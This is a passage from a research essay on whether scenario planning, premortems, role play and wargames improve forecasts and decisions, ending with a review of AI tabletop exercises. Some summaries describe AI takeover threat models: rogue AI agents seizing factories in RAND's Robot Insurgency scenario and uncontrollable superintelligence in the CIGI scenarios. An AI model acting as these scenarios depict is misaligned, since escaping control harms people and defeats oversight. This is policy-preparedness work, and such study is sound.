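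This was a harsh test, because Goodwin and colleagues had generated the graphs artificially and the scenarios contained no useful information about them, so the best response was to ignore the scenarios. Unlike these, a scenario about AI could contain a real argument that its readers had missed. But readers may still make the same mistake as the students and believe the story that best fits the latest news. They might favour an account of rapid takeover after a month of impressive new models, or one of stagnation after a fall in AI shares.

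Showing people contrasting scenarios can also distort their forecasts. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people's forecasts for one scenario became more extreme when they saw a second, opposite scenario.

They were also more confident in those forecasts, according to *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*. This is a problem for the usual grid of four scenarios, which planners make as different as possible. For example, the foundation staff who compared Town Hall with Palace might have scored a programme lower in one because they still had the other in mind.

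### How scenarios change what people choose

Scenario planners often say they aim to improve decisions, whether or not forecasts improve. Phadnis and colleagues tested this outside the laboratory, in three one-day workshops at US transport agencies. The agencies wanted advice on which roads, railways, ports and other projects to fund for the next thirty years. They invited experts from shipping firms, government and universities, and told them their views would inform the real plans.

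Each expert first judged the projects without any scenario. Phadnis and colleagues then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of professions in each group. Experts read their scenario, watched a video about it, discussed it, and voted on how useful each project would be in that future. They then judged the projects again. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios, compared the votes, and gave a final judgement.

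In the first workshop, experts had changed their recommendation or their confidence in it for 189 of 343 judgements (55 per cent) by the end of the day. In the second, they had done so for 198 of 285 (69 per cent). But increases and decreases in confidence nearly cancelled out in the second workshop, where the average was 0.811 beforehand and 0.814 afterwards on a scale where 1 means certainty.

Seeing a single scenario moved people toward projects that suited it. In the second workshop, when experts changed their minds about a project that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in the project's favour. When the group considered the project wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes were against it. The result is partly circular, because each expert's own vote helped decide which projects counted as useful. Still, it suggests a risk for AI safety, where one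 widely read story could attract researchers to projects useful mainly in that story.

Experts who were most confident at the start changed their minds least. In the second workshop, experts changed 71 per cent of all their judgements after one scenario, but only 37 per cent of those they had been certain about. If AI safety researchers are similar, a workshop on the later period would least affect those who are already sure that work on that period should wait.

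The third workshop tested whether scenarios made people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose among four ways to invest in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside for later decisions. The experts chose the least flexible option 65 per cent of the time before seeing several scenarios and 50 per cent of the time afterwards. Support for a more flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

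None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. Some people would probably have changed their answers after a day of discussing the projects, or even after filling in the same form twice. The experts in the third workshop also gave 13 answers each, so their 351 pairs of answers are much weaker evidence than the opinions of 351 people. Nobody yet knows whether the new choices were better. Flexibility is useful when the future is uncertain, but if a port never gets built, its benefits are lost.

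*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) compared scenario planning with the usual tools of business strategy in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the *framing bias*, in which describing the same options as gains instead of losses changes people's choices. Decisions made with scenario planning were also rated better, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decisions. People who have spent hours on an absorbing exercise may well rate their decisions highly whether or not the decisions are good.

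A study of real organisations has the same weakness. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) surveyed 170 people at ten US organisations before and after scenario projects. Participants reported relying more on intuition afterwards, as the researchers had expected. The researchers didn't test whether this led to better decisions, and they didn't choose participants at random.

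### Premortems and role play

In a premortem, people imagine that their own plan has failed and explain why. The method draws on *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which found that people explained an event more fully when they treated it as certain. The experiment didn't show that the additional reasons were correct, but this may not matter much to a team that wants a long list of possible problems and can discard the weak ones later.

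Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by asking students to review a plan for a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been too confident, and the experiment could not show this because it did not put the plan into practice. A premortem on research into the later period might therefore make people abandon a good project as easily as a bad one.

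Role play has better evidence of accuracy. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), Kesten Green asked some people to predict the decisions made in six real conflicts. Others acted out the parties' roles, and Green treated the decisions they reached as forecasts. More than 60% of the role-play forecasts were right, compared with less than a third of the unaided ones. Game theorists did only slightly better than the unaided forecasters.

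This is probably because people find it hard to work out in their heads how several parties will react to one another, and acting out the conflict shows them some of those reactions. That is a good reason to use wargames for questions such as how a government would respond if an AI company refused an inspection, but a weaker reason to use them for the decades after superintelligence arrives. Green's players were people imitating other people, in disputes that ended in one of a few known ways, whereas a game about those decades would need a long series of decisions, each of which could go wrong.

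### Questions that nobody can check for decades

Tournament questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for longer than 418, and forecasters could learn from their scores. By contrast, the last of Kuhn and Sniezek's fifty-year forecasts can't be scored until the 2040s, and forecasts about life after transformative AI may have no fixed date. Even in the tournament, people who said they were certain soon after a question opened were right only about 70 per cent of the time.

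A forecaster's record on near-term AI questions is some guide to how much weight their views on the later period deserve. LeCompte reports that people in Tetlock's study who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones, while expert hedgehogs were notably poor at long range. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell faster on topics where experts had no advantage even at short range. But the 2024 study covered things that change slowly, such as national borders, and transformative AI would make many things change quickly.

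People can also find errors of logic without waiting to see what happens. Suppose the foundation's staff give their four scenarios probabilities of 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent before describing them in detail, and 55, 30, 25 and 30 per cent afterwards. The new numbers add up to 140, so the staff know that the exercise has inflated their estimates. If they divide each number by 1.4, they get about 39, 21, 18 and 21 per cent, almost the same as before. Describing the scenarios made each one seem more likely but barely changed how likely they seemed relative to one another. If the corrected numbers had changed a lot, the staff could have looked for the argument that changed them and judged whether it was a good one.

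This check can't show whether the original estimates were right, which is the harder problem for anyone who hopes that scenarios will correct a bias toward the near term. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance of gradual disempowerment. A vivid story might correct one researcher's estimate from 1 to 10 per cent but also push a colleague's from 10 to 30 per cent. Schoemaker's idea of using one bias to offset another works only if the two happen to be about the same size, and without feedback nobody can tell when the correction has gone far enough.

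It would be easier to test whether scenarios change what researchers do. An experimenter could ask half the safety researchers in a group to write a scenario about the later period and the other half to write one about the next two years. Everyone would then divide an imaginary grant budget among the same projects and explain their choices. Reviewers who didn't know which scenario each person had written could grade the explanations. Repeating the exercise six months later would show whether any effect lasted. Phadnis and colleagues identify this as an open question about scenario planning in general.

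## Have these methods made companies, armies and governments better prepared?

It is hard to tell whether scenario planning helps companies do well or whether companies that are already doing well are more likely to plan. A rich firm with patient owners can afford to pay people to think about the next twenty years, and it would probably survive a shock better than its rivals even without their work. Experimenters avoid this problem through random assignment, but nobody randomly assigns companies or ministries to plan. To credit a method with better preparation, we would want to know that it revealed something the organisation would otherwise have missed, and that someone changed a decision for the better because of it.

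### Shell and the 1973 oil crisis

In October 1973, Arab oil producers imposed an embargo on Western countries that had supported Israel in the Yom Kippur War. Within weeks the price of crude oil rose from about $2.50 a barrel to $11. In a booklet celebrating forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) claims that the crisis shocked the world economy but not Shell, because its managers had already imagined it. The company says it gained billions of dollars as a result, by selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them.

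Pierre Wack, who led the scenario work, described a slower and more frustrating process in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). He recalled that the first set, from 1971, covered a sensible range of futures but gave managers nothing to act on. One of the four even assumed that oil-producing countries would triple their tax on each barrel in 1975. The managers were used to deciding whether to risk millions of dollars drilling where there might be no oil, but they could use geological theories to reason about those decisions, while the scenarios contained only raw uncertainty.

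Wack's team then worked out what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Wack concluded that no exporter had both large reserves and a great need for money. If so, supply could not keep growing as fast as demand, whatever the oil companies did.

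In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios to top management. In three of them, oil supplies ran short around 1975. The other three assumed that supplies would somehow be sufficient, and Wack included them mainly to show managers how much their usual optimism depended on. One of these required three "miracles". First, explorers would have to find enough oil in every major region at once, though Shell's staff put the chance at 30 per cent for each. (If there were only three regions and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be under 3 per cent.) Second, producing countries would have to run down their reserves as fast as consumers wished. Third, there could be no wars, accidents or surges in demand, because no spare capacity would remain.

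This got the attention of top management, who adopted scenario planning and decided to warn governments. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Shocked, he stopped trying to write good documents about the future and set out to change how managers pictured the world.

Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) are more critical of how scenario planning began at Shell. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, they write that the company ignored its first scenarios, from around 1970, because a small group of planners in London had not involved enough senior leaders. They think later scenarios had much more influence, though these were perhaps less farsighted.

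The scenarios also underestimated the crisis. Jefferson (2022), who joined Shell as chief economist a year after the January 1973 scenarios, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that their highest oil price was $6.15, a little over half of what oil soon cost. That was still far above $2.75, the highest price the planners could conceive of in January 1971 for any date up to 1975. The 1973 scenarios got the direction and underlying cause of the change right, but not its size or date. That can be enough for preparation, since some precautions can be taken without knowing when the event will happen.

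Historians disagree about how much difference Shell's scenarios made. In *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, Turnbull (2022) says that Bretton Fosbrook has questioned whether they affected Shell's strategy at all, and considers them more a product of business-school teaching than of business history. Turnbull found evidence in Wack's papers that they did influence the company, but also points out that other companies warned governments about shortages, a natural fear given the growing strength of the oil exporters. Madureira credits Wack, his colleague Ted Newland and the American diplomat James Akins with guessing what was coming. Evidently, people could foresee the crisis without scenario planning.

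The clearest sign that scenarios changed Shell's decisions is a bad investment in nuclear power. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power took a much larger share of the energy market, and the planners expected higher oil prices to encourage both. Jefferson says this led Shell to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, a company with a new type of nuclear reactor, in 1973. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and it sold its share back. Shell lost money on the nuclear growth it expected to follow from higher oil prices, even though its planners had correctly predicted the higher prices.

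Jefferson also remembers a success from the mid-1970s, when Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because sales seemed to be recovering. He convinced its planners that customers were only refilling their stocks, and says the team's medium-term scenarios helped him make the case. Both stories are one insider's recollections, and Jefferson acknowledges that some former colleagues remember events differently.

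Reliance on memory is a general problem with such cases. Shell's booklet says that the company's workshops had imagined new markets opening in Eastern Europe long before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, but Schoemaker and Phadnis list Shell among the organisations that failed to anticipate the fall. Both could be true, because a company that writes enough scenarios can usually find one that resembles what happened.

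### Do companies that plan ahead perform better?

Similar stories from elsewhere have the same weakness as Shell's. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail shops, but calls such examples anecdotal. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, complain that most of the literature asserts that scenario planning works but rarely has robust evidence.

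In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis made an early attempt to compare many companies. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) summarises their two surveys. In the first, 22 of the UK's 28 water companies replied, and 17 of them used scenario planning. Users tended to have rising returns on capital but falling standards of customer service, and the statistical evidence was weak. The second survey compared 50 computing consultancies that used scenarios with 50 that did not. Users had higher profits and returns on capital, and reported higher internal efficiency.

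The efficiency result surprised the researchers, because scenarios deal with events outside a company. The consultancies that used scenarios may have been better managed to begin with. Phadnis and colleagues raise this objection to the surveys as a whole, because their design can't rule out that stronger firms are more likely to plan.

Following companies over time is a better way to separate cause from effect. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, surveyed large European firms in autumn 2008 and looked up their results in 2015. They invited 467 firms and got usable answers from 83. They found profit figures for 70 of these and growth in stock-market value for 42.

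Rohrbeck and Kum compared each firm's foresight practices with what its market required, so a firm could do too much as well as too little. They scored the practices with 35 questions and the need for foresight with another ten, based on how complex and changeable the market was. Only 36 per cent of the firms had practices that matched their needs, which they called "vigilant". Another 16 per cent did more than they needed and were labelled "neurotic", while 48 per cent did too little.

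Seven years later, the vigilant firms had average profitability of 16 per cent, against 12 per cent for the whole sample. They made up 63 per cent of the most profitable fifth of firms in their industries and 24 per cent of the least profitable fifth. Their stock-market value had grown by 75 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for the whole sample. The value of neurotic firms fell by 6 per cent, the worst result of any group.

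Rohrbeck and Kum compared firms' preparedness with their profits in 2008 and found that the most profitable firms were on average less prepared than the least profitable ones. This makes it less likely that firms were vigilant merely because they were already successful and could afford better foresight. But it also means that many vigilant firms started from a low position, and firms tend to recover somewhat after a bad year whatever they do. Ordinary recovery could explain why 40 per cent of vigilant firms moved up in their industry's rankings, compared with 9 per cent of the others, but it explains less well why the vigilant firms ended up ahead.

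This is the best evidence that foresight helps firms, but it is weak. The top fifth of 70 firms is about 14, so each firm counts for around seven percentage points. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15 per cent as significant instead of testing whether it could be due to chance. Firms that chose to match their foresight to their markets may also have been better managed in other ways, even if their profits in 2008 didn't yet show it.

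Besides scenario planning, the survey also measured technology scouting, market research, experiments with new products and whether staff felt free to challenge assumptions. The successes that Rohrbeck and Kum describe include sugar-free chocolate, mobile payments and cars that appeal to young drivers. The firms behind them had noticed changes in their markets early, which is a different skill from imagining a society where most human work has lost its value.

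### Scenarios in government

The European Environment Agency commissioned its review from the RAND Corporation, the research organisation where modern scenario methods began. The reviewers examined 52 works that tried to evaluate scenarios and found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits people often claim. The two surveys by Phelps and colleagues were the only work they found that measured how scenarios affected an organisation's performance. Nobody had gone back to organisations that used scenarios to check whether their strategies had proved more robust.

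More recent work has not settled the question. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* found no significant effect of scenario planning on participants' views of how quickly their organisations could adapt.

Governments face some difficulties that companies don't. A scenario team at Shell knew whose decisions it wanted to influence, but an environmental problem may involve several ministries, regulators, farmers and local councils that want different things. Researchers who sat in on a scenario project at a Dutch planning institute found that the project's members had three conflicting ideas of what the two axes of their grid were for. The project went on to publish several documents that treated the axes differently. The review adds that long-term thinking can't provide a technical fix where short-term concerns drive decisions.

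The most relevant finding for AI safety is that scenarios often leave out sudden change. A US national security commission examined 20 sets of scenarios in 1999 and found that they mostly extrapolated existing worries and seldom considered startling changes. In another comparison of 22 scenario studies, half contained no sudden break with the present, including all of those based on computer models. So a group that already worries mainly about the near future could complete a scenario exercise and end up with a more detailed version of the same worries.

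Scenarios that are easy to use may be less informative. In workshops at a Californian water agency, managers and officials compared several ways of presenting the effects of climate change. They found traditional scenarios the easiest to understand and explain. But they got more useful information for planning from a method that uses a computer to test a plan in many possible futures and find the conditions in which it fails.

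### What pandemic exercises found

Governments had repeatedly rehearsed for pandemics before Covid-19 tested the results. *Module 1* (2024), the first report of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, includes a timeline of key exercises held between 2003 and 2018. Officials had therefore imagined a pandemic, whatever went wrong in the UK.

The best known of these is Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic in October 2016. According to Peters in *Lloyd*, a news article about evidence to the inquiry, the exercise's final report concluded that the UK's preparedness and response were "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. This diagnosis was accurate and came more than two years before Covid-19.

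The follow-up was much less impressive. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations were still incomplete in Scotland when Covid-19 arrived. The incomplete ones included checking that protective masks fitted the staff who would wear them and expanding the capacity of social care. The inquiry also heard that the government had kept the lessons secret from local councils. Councils run much of social care, so they did not get the report on one of the main weaknesses they would have had to fix.

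The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* explains that the follow-up to Cygnus was already two years behind schedule by 2019. Officials then delayed it further to prepare for shortages of food, fuel and medicine in case the UK left the European Union without a deal, a risk that, unlike the next pandemic, had a known date. Work on the period after transformative AI also has no date to plan around, which puts it at a disadvantage whenever it competes with work on the next model release.

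The United States ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, a new flu virus spread from China and killed about 586,000 Americans. Federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, states struggled to find out how to get equipment, and the country could not make protective gear and medicines quickly enough. The draft report was dated October 2019, about three months before the first confirmed American case of Covid-19. In those three months, officials could have clarified who was responsible for what, but they could hardly have built new factories. The exercise is therefore good evidence that such exercises can find real weaknesses, but we can learn little from it about whether governments would have fixed them with more time.

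### Did rehearsing flu narrow attention?

The inquiry found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that the inquiry criticised officials for planning only for influenza and neglecting other pathogens, such as coronaviruses. Existing flu drugs did not work against Covid-19, and planners who assume a flu virus will spread through the population whatever they do have little reason to prepare for mass testing and contact tracing.

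Cygnus can't have caused the UK's original focus on flu, because the UK wrote the flu strategy it tested in 2011, five years before the exercise. Cygnus may have strengthened that focus, since participants spent three days improving the response to the disease they already expected, and the experiments on individual judgement suggest that imagining one future can make others seem less likely.

The UK had also practised for a coronavirus. Exercise Alice, a smaller event in 2016, dealt with MERS, which had recently caused a large outbreak in South Korea. The exercise evidently wasn't enough to change the national strategy.

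Much of the preparation that Cygnus called for would have helped against both flu and Covid-19. In either pandemic, nurses need masks that fit and care homes need staff. The exercise's focus on flu therefore explains only part of the failure, and slow follow-up explains another large part. Pulse's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic*, which also covers the inquiry's findings, lists a failure to learn from past exercises and outbreaks separately from the excessive focus on flu.

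A similar division may apply to AI. An exercise about a stolen model or an AI-assisted cyberattack could improve things that would still matter much later, such as clear authority to shut a system down. It would not help with problems that appear only after AI has taken over most work. A field that ran many such exercises might come to think that the problems they cover are the whole subject.

### Wargames that navies and armies learned from or overruled

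Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College repeatedly simulated a war with Japan. The games helped persuade planners that a fleet sailing straight across the Pacific would arrive damaged and far from any repair yard. The navy gradually came to expect a slower campaign in which it would capture island bases on the way, which is broadly how it later fought. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the Second World War, said afterwards that only the suicide attacks by Japanese pilots near the end had surprised the navy.

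Nimitz's remark is hard to reconcile with the attack on Pearl Harbor. Schoemaker and Phadnis tell the story of a submarine captain who was returning there on 7 December 1941 and heard muffled explosions from the shore. Although his navy had been rehearsing a war with Japan for two decades, he told his lieutenant commander that the explosions must be blasting for the new road to Honolulu.

The college's games nevertheless had advantages over a single large exercise. Officers repeated them over many years with different players, so a result did not depend on one umpire or one roll of the dice. Many of the students later commanded ships and fleets, and took what they had learned with them. Nobody can say how much the games contributed to the eventual victory, since the United States also built far more ships and aircraft than Japan.

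Japanese officers played a much-criticised war game in May 1942 while preparing to attack the American base at Midway. According to a post-war account by Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese naval aviator, an umpire rolled dice for an attack by land-based American bombers and ruled that they had sunk two Japanese aircraft carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was in charge, reduced the number of hits so that only one sank. He later let even the sunken carrier take part in the next stage of the game. In the real battle a month later, the Americans sank all four Japanese carriers present.

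Ugaki's first ruling was reasonable, although people often tell this as a story about a commander who refused to hear bad news. In the real battle, the bombers that flew from Midway hit no carriers. Planes from American carriers did the damage, and Japanese planners had assumed that those ships would not be nearby when the attack began. The dice had produced an unrealistic number of hits, but the danger to the Japanese carriers was real. Ugaki corrected the number, and his staff did not ask what would happen if the American carriers arrived early.

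The US military also overruled the result of a much larger war game, Millennium Challenge 2002, which cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the imaginary enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that nobody could intercept them electronically, then attacked first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, his forces sank 16 American warships. The organisers brought the ships back and later restricted what he could do, and he gave up his command in protest.

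The organisers had a good reason to refloat the fleet, since thousands of troops were waiting to take part in live training and ending the exercise in its first days would have wasted most of it. The restrictions on Van Riper are harder to defend, because the exercise was also meant to test new ways of fighting, and beating an opponent who is not allowed to use his best ideas is weak evidence that those methods work. It would have been better to run the test separately from the training, so that Van Riper's success could stand without ruining the training.

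All these cases come from people looking back at famous wars and scandals. Few people tell stories about a wargame that correctly found nothing wrong, or one that persuaded a general to abandon a good plan. The cases show that wargames can expose weaknesses and that commanders can ignore them, but we can't work out from them how often either happens.

### When exercises lead to action

Exercises often identify the right problem, but acting on it is harder. Schoemaker and Phadnis list practices that help organisations act on scenarios, including flexible strategies, continuous monitoring and strong leadership. They draw mostly on cases they know first-hand, and Schoemaker founded a scenario-planning company, so they have an interest in concluding that scenario planning works when managers do it properly. The failures they describe are more instructive than their general advice.

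At a US transport company, senior managers had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to present their scenarios to the top executives. One engineer explained that they were trained to argue from data and that the scenarios might look like fiction. At a city water utility, planners handed their scenarios to operational managers who had no idea what to do with them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people wanted to take part.

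A chemical producer that Schoemaker and Phadnis call Alchemy did better. Around 2011 it tested its supply-chain strategy for Asia and the Pacific against four scenarios. The supply-chain leaders of 18 business units, who would have to carry out the strategy, took part and gave priority to projects that would be useful in several scenarios. By mid-2014 those projects were progressing smoothly, and the company was suspending projects that suited only one. This is unusually good evidence that scenarios affected decisions, though it doesn't show that they made the company more money.

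People are also more likely to act if they have something they can do. The European Environment Agency describes a failed project by Hodgkinson and Wright in which a company's senior managers avoided engaging with the scenarios because the future looked so bleak and their options so poor. Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008) compared a successful project with an unsuccessful one in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, and argue that unfavourable scenarios can reinforce an organisation's inertia if the exercise doesn't also identify a workable alternative. Similarly, if a vivid account of gradual disempowerment ends with humanity powerless and offers no first step, safety researchers could reasonably go back to problems they know how to start on.

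Someone also has to notice when a scenario is starting to come true. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces with everything except weapons, set up a "strategic radar" system. Every quarter, 15 experts each assessed about 20 signals of change from a list of around 100. They then chose the 20 or 30 most relevant and discussed them with managers. Through this system, the agency picked up early signs that companies were slowing their use of radio tags to track goods, and adjusted its plans sooner than it otherwise would have.

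The link between scenarios and budgets is the least documented. Schoemaker and Phadnis blame rigid budgets for making managers treat uncertainty as a threat, but they don't describe an organisation that built its scenarios into its budget. Their closest suggestion is to commit money in stages. For example, a company that is unsure about future demand can build part of a factory now and decide later whether to finish it. This costs more than building it all at once if demand turns out to be high, but much less if demand collapses.

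Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that each UK government publish the findings of a pandemic exercise within three months and a plan of action within six. The Inquiry also recommended putting all exercise reports and emergency plans in one online archive that everyone involved in preparedness can use. These rules would have made it much harder to keep the lessons of Cygnus from local councils. They would not by themselves have ensured that staff were trained to fit masks, since a government can publish a plan and then spend the money on something else.

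Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise that the UK held in autumn 2025, is a chance to see whether such rules help. On the inquiry's timetable, findings would be due in early 2026 and an action plan a few months later. The number of recommendations completed after two or three years would be a better measure of the exercise's success than the number of people who took part. It would be useful to publish the completion figure even if another emergency has intervened.

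AI safety research has no minister or chief executive who could order it to change direction, so it resembles environmental policy more than it resembles Shell. Funders come closest to having that authority. Suppose the foundation from the earlier example wants to run a wargame about a world in which only governments and large companies have good AI advisers. The game is worth running only if the foundation commits beforehand to acting on the results. It could set aside a tenth of its next round of grants to address whatever weaknesses the players find, name one staff member to spend the money, and set a date for that person to report how they spent it.

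## What have AI wargames and tabletop exercises found, and how far ahead do they look?

Researchers have run hundreds of exercises in which people act out the arrival of very powerful AI. Those with published results are mostly about a race or an emergency, and most end while humans are still making the important decisions.

### A race played with cards and dice

Intelligence Rising is one of the oldest of these games. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions about how AI might develop, according to the game's page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It now has five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game.

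Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which four teams play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI. Over a series of turns, the teams bargain and decide which policies to adopt and which AI technologies to develop. A full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that they had tried hard to shorten it but failed, and that online players tended to lose interest or start answering emails.

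Three facilitators later pooled the lessons from 43 games they had run between 2020 and 2024, which took almost 200 hours to play. In these games, companies usually ended up racing, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". Misinformation and bias caused problems long before AI became that powerful. Gruetzemacher added that the race depends heavily on who holds power in the United States.

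These lessons are the facilitators' own observations from a structured exercise, and nobody measured how the games affected the players. People who have watched dozens of games will notice patterns that a single player can't, but they also have expectations about what they will see. A game between rival states and companies is also likely to produce a race. The facilitators' observation that AI can develop along wildly different paths is more informative, because the games began from much the same starting point.

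### RAND's simulated security council

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are much shorter. In the standard form, ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefs them on a crisis, the players discuss their aims and options and recommend a course of action. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. Some runs end with players working backward from the crisis to identify steps that could have prevented it.

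The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can easily repeat it with different people. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all players. By 2026 there had been hundreds of runs, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six of these runs in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the scenario, US intelligence first learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

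Players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check them quickly. Many recommended more investment and looser energy regulations. Players disagreed about China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct Chinese AI, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

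How far players would go depended largely on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. So in a two-hour meeting about an immediate crisis, players based their decisions partly on beliefs about what would happen long afterwards, which nobody in the room could check.

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread around the world and started taking over factories.

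Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. Because the United States could hardly do both at once, players looked for steps that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

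Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others objected that people might smash equipment the country needed for its recovery. In all four runs, players thought the United States should set up a private channel to China before any such crisis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, it causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning.

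*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND sessions in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, in a form that is much harder for governments to monitor.

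The officials had not agreed on when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They were also reluctant to act against FlowGPT's developer, because that would mean admitting their own government had backed the wrong company.

Several findings in this series follow almost directly from the script. Players who aren't told who attacked them will want to find out, and players in a pandemic will wish they had known about it sooner. Officials can still use the resulting lists to see what is missing, but the lists don't show that these gaps matter more than gaps in some other crisis. The players' disagreements are better evidence of how a real meeting might go, since the script didn't assign sides.

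The results also depend on who played. Of the 50 members of the four Robot Insurgency groups, only 17 were current or former US government officials, and 11 of those were in the same group. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so the three groups with few officials mainly show how analysts think officials should respond.

### Exercises that look further ahead

RAND's most recent report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), comes closer to the period after transformative AI. It draws on 26 games about profound economic disruption from advanced AI, more than the 20 runs of Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift combined. The players discussed what a country would need during a period when its economy, the legitimacy of its institutions and its control over technology might all collapse. Their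 recommendations cover preparing for and getting through such a period, but not how people would live and govern themselves afterwards.

A one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 was more ambitious. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, held it with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry.

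In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota built five scenarios for 2030 from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are close to the lead. In the first scenario, progress stalls and misuse is the main danger. In the second, AI is advanced but still below AGI, and people gradually lose their place in decision-making. The other three involve superintelligence. In one, competition between several controllable systems may lead to a very fast war between their owners. In another, a single owner uses a controllable system to establish a global tyranny. In the last, nobody can control the superintelligence.

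This exercise looked beyond the arrival of transformative AI and produced some recommendations that governments could begin to act on now. One is to identify areas of life, or levels of automation, beyond which a country might limit its use of AI so that people don't gradually lose control. Another is to build checks and balances that would prevent one leader or company from controlling the most powerful systems. Most of the participants' other proposals depend on international agreements, including one to prevent the development of superintelligence until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process.

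Participants in the Ottawa workshop, however, could only discuss the five futures, not change them as players in a wargame can. They also had to cover five very different worlds in a day. 2030 was only five years away, so even the scenarios with superintelligence could cover little of the time after its arrival.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a game in which AI is one of the players. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which AI rapidly became more capable.

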